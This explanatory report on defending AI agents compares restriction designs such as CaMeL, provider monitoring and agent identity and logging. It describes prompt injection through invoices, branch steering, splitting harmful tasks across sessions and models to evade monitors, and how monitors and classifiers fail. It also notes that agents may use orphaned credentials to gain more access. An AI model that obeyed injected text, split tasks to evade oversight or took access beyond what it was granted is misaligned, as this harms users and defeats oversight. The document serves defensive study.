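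GPT-5.5 is an awkward case for advocates of restriction. With CaMeL, it completed about 20 percentage points fewer tasks, yet none of the benchmark's attacks had succeeded against it without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, since attackers in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model they tried. CaMeL's guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet, and a benchmark of known attacks can't measure the value of that protection. But a company that uses CaMeL gets fewer tasks done every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

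*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's data policies halves the number of tasks it completes in AgentDojo's banking section. The paper also identifies gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. For example, CaMeL can miss a secret that influences a value through a branch the program did not take.

### Designs that followed CaMeL

Garby and colleagues built an agent in a new programming language that attaches a label to every value, and they proved in Lean that the language tracks these labels soundly. With enforcement always on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

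CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before the agent calls any tool. It maps every path the agent could take under the plan and tests the map against rules about whole sequences of actions. For instance, a company could require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from its network. If a plan breaks this rule, CaMeLoT returns the path that breaks it, and the model can repair the plan. With CaMeL alone, the company might discover the missing approval only after a long and expensive investigation.

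Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, question how researchers measure the effect of these defences on an agent's usefulness. The defences can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but that comparison assumes the unprotected agent may act without approval. Many real products ask for approval before every consequential action. When Kolluri and colleagues counted only tasks completed without any approval, an ordinary agent running OpenAI's o3-mini completed 24.3%. FIDES, a design related to CaMeL, completed 50.1%, and their own agent, Prudentia, completed 59.1%.

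Prudentia does better because its planner has access to the policies and can search for a plan that satisfies them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document rather than approve each action that follows from it, so an email with ten errands takes one decision instead of ten. But a user who vouches for an email without noticing a hidden instruction gives the attacker a trusted channel.

None of this makes untrusted data harmless. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and describes "branch steering", in which false visual cues lead an agent to choose a dangerous path that its plan already allows. The later *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds limits on individual branches as a defence. False data is also a problem outside computer use. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic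 Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that planted it succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its policies on.

### A procurement agent under CaMeL

An employee might ask the procurement agent to pay the invoice in an email. CaMeLoT includes a rule for payments of this kind:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

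$\mathbf{AG}$ means that the rule holds at every point on every possible path, and "tainted" means that a value derives from untrusted data. So the agent may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source.

This blocks fraudulent invoices, but it also blocks every honest one, because suppliers write their own invoices. *PlanGuard* (2026) acknowledges a similar difficulty with a different defence, in which a planner isolated from the email can confirm that the user wanted to pay something but cannot check the details.

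The company can get around this by changing the request. For example, the employee could ask the agent to pay for order 4417 if the invoice matches it. The privileged model writes a program that looks up the order and the supplier's account in the company's own records, has the quarantined model extract the total from the invoice, and compares the two totals with ordinary code. If they match, the program pays the amount in the order to the account on file. Otherwise it sends the case to a person.

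A hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details now fails, because the program has no step for editing them. At most, a false invoice could trigger an early payment of the agreed sum to the real supplier. A supplier that really has changed banks will have to wait for an employee to update the records, but that is a small inconvenience to accept for stopping one of the most obvious frauds.

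The design wouldn't stop every version of the attack in the Five Eyes scenario, where a criminal takes over a minor tool and sends the agent crafted requests. CaMeL can treat the tool's output as untrusted data, but its protection depends on the tool's software working as intended. CaMeL also trusts whoever counts as the user. If the agent treats requests from other programs as an employee's, the criminal can ask for a payment directly. The company would still need to check at each call who is asking and whether that person may approve the payment.

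### Work that needs the forbidden combination

The main objection to restriction is that much of what people want from agents requires combining the abilities that these rules keep apart. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, search a private inbox and send replies. Meta concedes that some popular uses do not fit its rule, such as background processes where stopping for human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Frequent approval requests also weaken the safeguard, because people start approving them without checking.

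Defenders of restriction can reply that the drawbacks depend on whether the agent needs untrusted content to decide what to do next. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments and upvote posts on simulated websites that contain injected instructions. The agent can do both tasks without reading the untrusted text. Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for approval, and with each of the four models it completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent, which the injected text often confused.

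The procurement example is similar, since the company's own records could supply everything except the total to be checked. The objection still holds for tasks like carrying out a to-do list in a stranger's email. The agent has to read the list to know what to do, so somebody must vouch for the email, approve the actions or accept the risk.

Restricting agents does less to prevent misuse by the people who run them. Avoiding Willison's trifecta or using CaMeL protects an honest user from a hostile stranger, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly assume that the user is trustworthy. An attacker who runs their own agent chooses its tools, grants its permissions and can approve every action it proposes. Meta lists helping attackers among the problems its rule does not address.

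Inside an organisation, restriction still helps if the agent has only the permissions of the person making the request. An update agent limited to the insider's permissions could not have deleted the firewall logs. To defend against hijacking, David C similarly recommends lowering a model's privileges to those of the person whose content it is processing.

The employee who secretly owns a supplier is a harder case, because each of the four requests is within that employee's authority. The company could use an old accounting control and require different people to register suppliers and approve payments. But a criminal who runs an agent at home faces only the restrictions that the model's provider imposes, including limits on who may use the model.

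## The case for monitoring how agents are used

A provider cannot choose the tools that attackers give their own agents, but it receives every request those agents send to its model. People who favour monitoring want providers, and the organisations that deploy agents, to leave most capabilities in place and use what they can see to look for the few people who abuse them.

The best argument for monitoring how agents are used is that harmful and harmless work often consist of the same steps. A bank's security engineer and a thief may both ask an agent to scan the bank's servers for flaws, write a script to test one of them and export a table of customer records. The engineer then fixes the flaw, while the thief sells the records. A provider that removes the agent's ability to scan stops the engineer as well as the thief.

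In an account of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and banning them barely affects honest users. Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws, carry almost no risk. The two categories in between are low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. Whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation, and it is rarely possible to establish either from the request alone.

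Anthropic nevertheless chose to block high-risk dual use on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to people it trusts. It also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier interrupts honest programmers more often to keep attackers from something they could get elsewhere.

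Before launching its computer-use tool, which lets a model operate a computer, Anthropic found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. It released the tool anyway, with new detection methods and the option to disable it for accounts that showed signs of misuse. If the detection works, Anthropic can stop spammers from using the tool without withdrawing it from everyone else.

### What a monitor reads, when it judges and how it scores

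Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by three design choices. Its view is the part of the record it reads. Its cadence is the set of points at which it makes a judgement. Its scoring function turns what it has read into a number that expresses suspicion. If $C$ is the set of messages at which the monitor judges and $\sigma_t$ is its score at message $t$, it raises its first flag at

$$t^* = \min\{t \in C : \sigma_t \geq \theta\}$$

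where $\theta$ is a threshold that the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks and flags more harmless work.

The simplest monitor in their study reads only the agent's latest message and rates the action in it. Another reads the whole conversation so far and judges it after every message, including those from the user and from tools. A third also reads the whole conversation but rates only what the agent is doing. Each uses a language model that scores from 1 to 10.

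A monitor with a wider view can connect Monday's scan with Thursday's export, but this requires storing Monday's data. More frequent judgements can stop an agent sooner, but they take more computing power and create more chances for a false alarm. The poor results of content-based monitors on injection attacks showed that the scoring question matters too.

### From single requests to human investigators

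A request classifier checks one request or response at a time. It needs no history and can block a request before the model answers. In the bank example, it could stop a request for ransomware but would have little basis for telling the engineer's scan from the thief's.

A session monitor follows an agent through a whole task. It could detect that the export came straight after a successful break-in and that the records were going to an unfamiliar address. The thief can evade it by scanning in one session and exporting in another.

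An account monitor connects sessions over days or weeks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a risk score that Anthropic developed and applied to 832 banned accounts. The score adds components for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential impact. It doesn't multiply them because that would give zero to somebody who had built working malware but had no known victim yet.

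Human investigators handle the cases that automated systems miss or cannot settle. Anthropic says its team finds suspicious activity, works out what the user was doing, identifies the person or group where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. The company then uses the findings to improve its classifiers and may share them with governments. Anthropic (2025) also describes software that summarises large numbers of conversations, so that investigators can look for patterns without reading every one.

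### The layers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies combine several of these monitors with models trained to refuse harmful requests. On Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers run during the conversation. When they block a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8. A slower layer searches stored activity for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction and discarding it immediately is not enough. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5.

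Anthropic also collects some of the context that a request lacks through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which lets approved security professionals do work that the safeguards would otherwise block. The program has three tiers. The lowest covers tasks such as incident response and malware analysis, the next covers penetration testing, and the highest covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids. Applicants must verify their identity and describe their work, and most must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. The bank's engineer can thus get access that a stranger would be denied, usually in return for closer monitoring.

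OpenAI built its 2026 safeguards around GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes in its threat model decomposition attacks spread across sessions, accounts, products and tools. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get past its cybersecurity training, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers have to deal with the rest:

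- Safety classifiers look for misuse, and some of them read the model's internal activity as well as its text.
- A separate monitor checks an agent's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, even when its user is honest. It can pause a task in ChatGPT or Codex and ask the user to review the action, while a task that runs through OpenAI's programming interface simply stops.
- Offline detection looks for misuse after the event, so that OpenAI can disrupt the people behind it.
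- Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests. For these users, the monitoring systems also take more context into account.

When a monitor flags activity, OpenAI may block the output, send the request to a less capable model or escalate the case for enforcement. Automated and human reviewers assess how severe the activity is and whether the user has done it before.

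### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a provider handles one million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 94% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. These rates roughly match what one of Pramod and colleagues' monitors achieved on decomposition attacks, but the number of malicious sessions is a guess.

The monitor detects 94 attacks, but it also flags 10% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, producing nearly 100,000 false alarms. A reviewer would have to read more than 1,000 flagged sessions for each real attack. At ten minutes a session, reviewing them all would take about nine people a year, and a large provider may handle a million sessions in a day.

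With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same catch rate, the monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms. One person could review them in under five weeks.

| False-positive rate | Attacks found | False alarms | Share of flags that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 94 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 8.6% |
| 0.01% | 94 | 100 | 48% |

The last column follows from

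$$\text{share} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the proportion of sessions that are malicious, $r$ is the catch rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate. Because $\pi$ is only 0.0001, harmless sessions dominate the result. Raising the catch rate from 94% to 100% would find six more attacks, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 0.1% would remove about 99,000 false alarms. This is why the false-positive rate largely decides whether monitoring is practicable.

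An operator can't move down the table just by raising the threshold, because a higher threshold also lets more attacks through. One solution is to use several monitors in sequence. If a second, slower monitor rechecked all the flagged sessions and wrongly upheld 1% of the false alarms, about 1,000 false alarms would remain. If it also recognised 94% of the real attacks it received, the two monitors together would find 88 of the original 100. But this works only if the monitors make different mistakes. If both flag any mention of a software exploit, the second will clear very few of the first one's false alarms.

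Account histories can help even more. Suppose the million sessions come from 50,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and five of those accounts produce all 100 malicious sessions. At the original 10% false-positive rate, an honest account would receive two flags on average and a malicious one about 19. If errors were independent across sessions, a provider that investigated only accounts with at least ten flags could expect to find all five attackers and less than one honest user.

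In practice, the errors would not be independent. A penetration tester's legitimate work looks suspicious every day, so the tester would soon have as many flags as a criminal. A longer history would only add to these false alarms, but programmes that verify security professionals can reduce them.

How many false alarms a provider can tolerate also depends on what happens after a flag. A silent second check doesn't affect the user, a switch to a weaker model gives them a worse answer, and losing access is more serious. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that suspicious activity can get a customer's whole organisation temporarily suspended if the customer has not given each end user a separate identifier. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a plan to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases. An honest user who is flagged would then lose one answer instead of an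 account, but a check on a single request can't connect it with earlier ones.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. It also counts 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000, or slightly more than one in ten, succeeded. These figures can't give a false-positive rate because they don't include the number of harmless accounts that Anthropic checked, and some people may not appeal against a mistaken ban. The bans also cover every kind of policy violation.

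### Stolen data cannot be recalled

A monitor may recognise an attack only after the damage is done, and the faster the attack, the more likely this is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a breach of a software company in which criminals were stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another case, they used one stolen developer token, a credential for a software service, to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An investigator who opened either case the next morning would be too late to protect that victim.

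Supporters of monitoring can answer that the faster layers act while the agent is working, and that many attacks can be detected before the theft. In one of Pramod and colleagues' transcripts, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 but doesn't send the stolen data to the attacker until message 68. A monitor that stopped the agent at the phishing email would prevent the theft.

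Monitors have less time to intervene when an agent has been hijacked. Attackers reached their goal a median of ten messages after the agent's first harmful commitment in the decomposition attacks, but only two messages after it in the injection attacks. An organisation can compensate by holding bulk exports and other irreversible actions until a monitor has checked them, as with the procurement agent's payments.

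### Monitoring as surveillance

Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is a form of surveillance. The longer a provider follows an account, the more data it has to keep, and many regulated companies found Anthropic's 30-day retention hard to accept. But retention has some benefits for honest users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists fewer false positives among Anthropic's reasons for keeping the data.

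Both companies have responded with designs that separate automated monitoring from human access. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the stored activity in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's systems analyse the data automatically and send any flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI began testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers in August 2026. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and that OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

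These designs answer much of the privacy objection, but they shift work and trust to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and that Anthropic never explains why it needs 30 days in particular. The customer's reviewers are also a weak safeguard if the customer or one of the reviewers is the attacker. OpenAI can still act on its limited signal, but it can't check the alert against the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals and incidents among the challenges such systems still face.

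### Attackers who change accounts

An attacker who loses one account can open another, or split an attack across several from the start. Stolen accounts are even harder to deal with, because their history belongs to an honest customer. The criminals in Anthropic's report spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an API key stolen from one victim. An API key is a credential that lets software use a model and charges the use to the key's owner.

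Providers can respond by looking for connections between accounts and for sudden changes within one. Anthropic's enterprise system, for example, checks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. Providers can also make the most useful accounts harder to get and keep. Anthropic may ask individual applicants to its verification programme for a live selfie and a passport or similar document, and it requires organisations to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the stolen key would have stopped working within a week, although a thief who still had access to the victim's systems might have been able to steal its replacement.

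These measures make each new account more expensive for an attacker who wants a provider's best model, but they don't affect one who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware. No provider can monitor that use, so only the intended victim's own monitoring might detect the attack.

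## The case for building records and identities into agents

A victim's monitoring is only as reliable as the evidence it uses. In the Five Eyes procurement scenario, that evidence was an audit log that made the fraud look legitimate. People who favour instrumenting agents argue that this problem is general. They say a permission rule can't block the wrong person unless the system can identify who is asking, and a monitor can't distinguish fraud from routine work without a record of who wanted the work done and what the agent had read.

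In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use "visibility" to mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They compare it with the performance reviews and financial audits that employers and shareholders use to check on people who act for them. Agents should be easier to check than people in one respect, because, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out, developers can design them to record their activities automatically and in detail.

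### Who is acting, and for whom

People often share their passwords with agents or run agents under their own user accounts, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Other software then can't distinguish the agent from the person. Many agents also hold long-lived API keys, which work for anyone who obtains them. Both habits undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action even if that person denies it.

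The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys. Organisations using agents should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an identity should belong to one running copy of an agent, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical sub-agents apart.

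An identity can also connect agents with one another and with people. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest that an ID could link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which would help if someone had split a harmful task among them. They also propose "identity binding", verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The name need not be public, just as a passer-by can note a licence plate but needs the registry to find the driver.

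Suppose an employee asks the procurement agent to pay for order 4417. With these devices in place, the payment could work as follows:

1. The company's identity service verifies the employee and the agent, and issues a token that names both. The token covers one payment for order 4417 and expires after ten minutes.
2. The agent presents the token to the financial system and proves that it holds a matching private key. A thief who had copied only the token couldn't use it.
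3. The financial system checks that this employee may approve this payment, and records both names.

Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing the password, has extensions for narrow permissions and for tokens tied to a key.

In the Five Eyes scenario, the attacker's requests would arrive without an employee's token, so the financial system would reject them. The request to clean up the firewall logs would carry the name of an insider who has no right to delete them. The employee who secretly owns a supplier would still get paid, but all four requests would carry the same name, which would give an auditor a lead.

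### What the agent did

A list of tool calls is rarely enough to explain an incident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls for a record of the whole chain of execution, including messages between agents, intermediate outputs and relevant context. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants logs to show which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved and any change to its privileges. It recommends running agents in isolated areas where they cannot write to the logs.

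Engineers can make tampering visible with a hash chain. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The fingerprint of each log entry $e_i$ also depends on the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

The symbol $\|$ means the two are joined. Altering an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so an auditor who keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere can detect the change. The auditor can't use the chain to detect an event that nobody logged.

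A second log can help if the first is falsified. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues propose that both the company running an agent and the companies providing its tools keep records. An attacker who took over the minor tool in the procurement scenario might falsify its log, but the financial system would still have its own record of the payment.

They also point out that some harm appears only after an agent has stopped running, and that another agent may continue its work using the same memory. Investigators may then need to combine both agents' logs. The procurement agent saved a false note and skipped a supplier's checks because of it a month later. A company that kept its logs for two weeks would no longer have the log of the session in which the attack took place.

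### Where the information came from

Origin labels record the source of what an agent reads and remembers. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, proposes tracking the origin of prompts and data so that organisations can consider it when deciding what an agent may do. CaMeL does this for values within a single task, but a label on persistent context has to last across sessions.

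With such a label, the note saying that a supplier had passed its checks would include the date, the session and the source, a quotation from outside the company. A rule could forbid the agent from using an outsider's document as grounds for skipping a check. An investigator who found the false note could also search for everything else the agent had saved from the same quotation.

The scaffolding should label each memory note with its source, because a hijacked model could write a false label. But the scaffolding can record only what the model read, not which document led it to write the note. The cautious solution is to list everything the model read in that session. As the agent summarises old notes and combines them with new ones, though, most of its memory may end up labelled "outside source", which would make the label little use as a warning.

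A similar idea can be applied to tool descriptions. The publisher signs the description with a private key, and the scaffolding checks the signature with the matching public key before adding the description to the prompt. This would expose a description altered after the company approved it. It would also help against what the Australian Signals Directorate calls tool "squatting", in which attackers publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. The agencies recommend signing authorised commands and instructions, and limiting agents to approved tools and versions.

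A signature shows who published a description, but not whether the publisher is honest. If the compromised procurement tool kept its description and returned false results, its signature would still be valid. Certification can fail similarly. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it did not.

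### Decoys and snapshots

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate process has any reason to use. The company could leave a fake banking key among the procurement agent's files, and any attempt to use it would set off an alarm.

Decoys are attractive because they cause few false alarms. In the earlier example, 100 of a million sessions were malicious. If a decoy caught only 20 of those attacks and one harmless session set it off, about 95% of its alarms would be real, compared with 0.09% for the monitor that flagged 10% of harmless sessions.

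Agents make it less safe to assume that anyone who uses a decoy key is a thief. NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access. An honest user's agent might therefore try the decoy after running into an obstacle. The company would still want to stop the agent, but it would be wrong to treat the user as a thief.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses a related device called a canary to trace an unknown agent to its owner. An investigator places distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the agent's vendor searches its records for that text. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. For owners who try to evade tracing, the researchers designed canaries that survive paraphrasing, and found that removing them also makes the agent worse at its task. The method needs a vendor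 with records to search, so it can't identify a criminal running an open-weight model at home.

Snapshots, which are saved copies of a system's earlier state, can help a company undo the damage once it has found an attack. The procurement company could use one to restore a supplier's bank details or the agent's memory. But if it discovered a false note after a month, restoring the old memory would also erase a month of legitimate notes. Origin labels would let staff delete only the notes that came from the attacker's document.

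Reversing a payment requires the bank's help, and some actions can't be undone at all. Chan and colleagues also worry about moral hazard, since developers and users who can easily undo mistakes have less reason to prevent them. They suggest treating rollback like insurance, with a premium or a deductible for those who use it.

### What deployed agents record

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined the documentation of 30 widely used agents, as it stood at the end of 2025. Few of the agents had records or identities of the kind described here:

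| Documented practice | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Shows a detailed trace of actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Shows summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces | 6 |
| Offers no usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| Publishes stable identifiers and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Presents itself to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser | 6 |
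| Signs its requests to websites cryptographically | 1 |

The exception in the last row was OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, and developers gave substantive comments on only four of them, so some products may record more than their developers have documented.

Companies that use agents report similar gaps. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system in all their environments. Another 46% could do so in some environments. End-to-end session tracing was in place for 45% of respondents, and 43% had audit logs that include context, while 19% had neither.

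Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell AI agents from humans. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) gives the survey's wording as "very clearly", so some of the 68% may be able to tell them apart most of the time. The same survey found that 43% of organisations use shared or generic accounts for agents, and 31% sometimes let agents operate under a person's identity. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey (2026), 84% doubted that they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access. Aembit commissioned the first survey and Strata Identity the second. Both sell identity software, so they benefit from alarming results.

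Standards for agents are at an early stage. In their paper, Booth and colleagues were still asking basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain and how to tie its actions to a human's authorisation. The paper received over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In comments on a separate NIST request about securing agents, companies including Okta and Cloudflare called for unique credentials that an organisation can revoke at machine speed (Technology Policy Institute, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026*, 2026).

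NIST plans to build a demonstration of how to identify and authorise agents, but it is still inviting comments on NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The first phase covers agents inside companies and leaves out unknown agents from elsewhere, which are the ones a victim would most need to identify.

### A gap in Copilot Studio's logs

A company may discover only during an investigation that its records are incomplete. In August 2025, researchers at the software company Datadog created a test agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for building agents. They changed the agent's settings and waited a day for the changes to appear in the log. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that four kinds of change left no entry, including changes to the login requirement and to the recording of conversations,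 even though Microsoft's documentation listed all four as logged. Somebody with editing rights could have exposed a company's data to outsiders, and its security team would have had no record of the change or of the conversations that followed.

Microsoft rated the problem as important and fixed it by early October. Datadog later found that two of the four events were again missing or appeared only occasionally. In March 2026, Microsoft replied that its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. Investigators could still have learned from sign-in records who had used Copilot Studio, but not what those people had changed.

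Datadog found this gap by performing known actions and looking for them in the log. Companies can run the same test on their own agents. A hash chain would not have revealed the gap, because it detects changes to logged entries and these actions were never logged.

Ordinary use of an assistant can also go unrecorded. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot reportedly let people read and summarise files without creating an audit entry (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1218*). TonyRedmond (2025) reported in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that Microsoft had fixed a problem with missing file data, and that audit records now include details of the SharePoint files Copilot consults.

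### Innocent-looking records and sensitive logs

A hijacked agent's actions can look legitimate even in complete and accurate records. If an authorised employee asks the procurement agent to process a quotation that contains a hidden instruction, the log will show a genuine employee, an approved agent and a valid token, but it should also show what the employee asked for, what the agent read and what it did next. An investigator can then find where the agent departed from the request and examine the document it had just read.

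Human approval can make the record more misleading. NIST warns that people can click "allow" by reflex. If an employee does this for a payment, the log will show that they approved it, even though they never considered it. If agents ask for approval less often, and only for decisions that matter, each recorded approval is better evidence that someone considered the decision.

The records are also hard to read. The Australian Signals Directorate describes agents' logs as large, loosely structured and often repetitive. An agent may respond differently if given the same prompt again, so investigators can't rely on repeating a session to find out what happened. This makes the original record more valuable.

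Privacy is a more serious difficulty. If agents do much of people's work, a record of what the agents did would also reveal much about their users' lives, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper. An attacker who obtained such a record could find valuable targets and learn which services their agents use.

Microsoft's main audit log contains only metadata about Copilot conversations, according to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*. Investigators who want to read the prompts need a separate tool for legal and compliance work. This protects users, but the metadata alone wouldn't reveal an instruction hidden in a quotation.

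Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more detail about riskier activities and limiting who can see it. Most staff might see only summary statistics or records without names, while an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing identifiable records. The procurement company could, for example, keep full records of payments but only brief ones of calendar entries.

Finally, logging a payment doesn't stop it. In the Aembit survey, 39% of respondents said they relied only on logging and monitoring after the event to control sensitive actions, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. Supporters of instrumentation can reply that it also includes controls that intervene, such as registries that shut out unknown agents and tokens that end an agent's access when they expire. Records may also deter insiders, who know that the company can trace a fraudulent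 request back to them.

They are less likely to deter a criminal who runs an agent at home. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that businesses could report incidents involving such agents or refuse to deal with any agent that has no ID. That works only if many businesses recognise the same IDs and can tell an agent from a human visitor, which is difficult while some agents look like ordinary browsers. Rollback, by contrast, can help a company even if no one else adopts it.

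## Can a monitor recognise harm spread over harmless-looking steps?

Complete records of an agent's work are little use to a defender who can't recognise an attack in them. Decomposition attacks are especially hard to recognise because no single request achieves the harmful goal. An attacker can also spread the requests over several sessions, accounts or companies, so that each monitor sees only a few. Whether a monitor detects the attack depends largely on how many of the steps it sees together and how many honest people make the same requests.

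### Harm from combinations of safe models

AI developers usually test a new model alone when checking whether criminals could misuse it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that this can miss attacks that use several models together. Many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy, harmful one. An attacker can give the difficult part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the harmful part to a weak model that accepts them.

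In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, the attacker wanted working code with a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then a leading model, never produced any. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model, succeeded 2% of the time. When the job was split so that Opus wrote sound code and Llama added the flaw, the success rate was 43%. When Llama did both parts of the split job, the rate was only 3.3%, so most of the gain came from the stronger model rather than from the splitting. GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact rates are uncertain, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

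Opus wrote only ordinary code in this experiment, and another model carried out the harmful step. Even a perfect monitor at Opus's provider, reading every request, could not have inferred the attack, because those requests, even taken together, did not amount to the harmful goal.

### Whole tasks and split tasks

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested agents that act through tools. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, such as falsifying an audit trail or tampering with invoices, in a test environment with databases, code repositories, messaging and file storage. Seven agents received each task both whole and split into three to nine steps. The researchers cleared the agent's conversation history between steps to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for each step, so only the agent's changes to the environment carried over.

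| | Six of the agents | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the whole task | 88.3–96.4% | 23.8% |
| Refused at least one step of the split task | 5.5–16.6% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed the whole task | At most 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Fully completed the split task | 42.7–68.3% | 32.0% |

The six agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Refusals accounted for 2.8% to 32.1% of failures on split tasks, depending on the agent. Split tasks usually failed because the agent made a mistake, which is poor protection because developers are working to eliminate such mistakes. But stronger models are not always more dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently because they overthought them.

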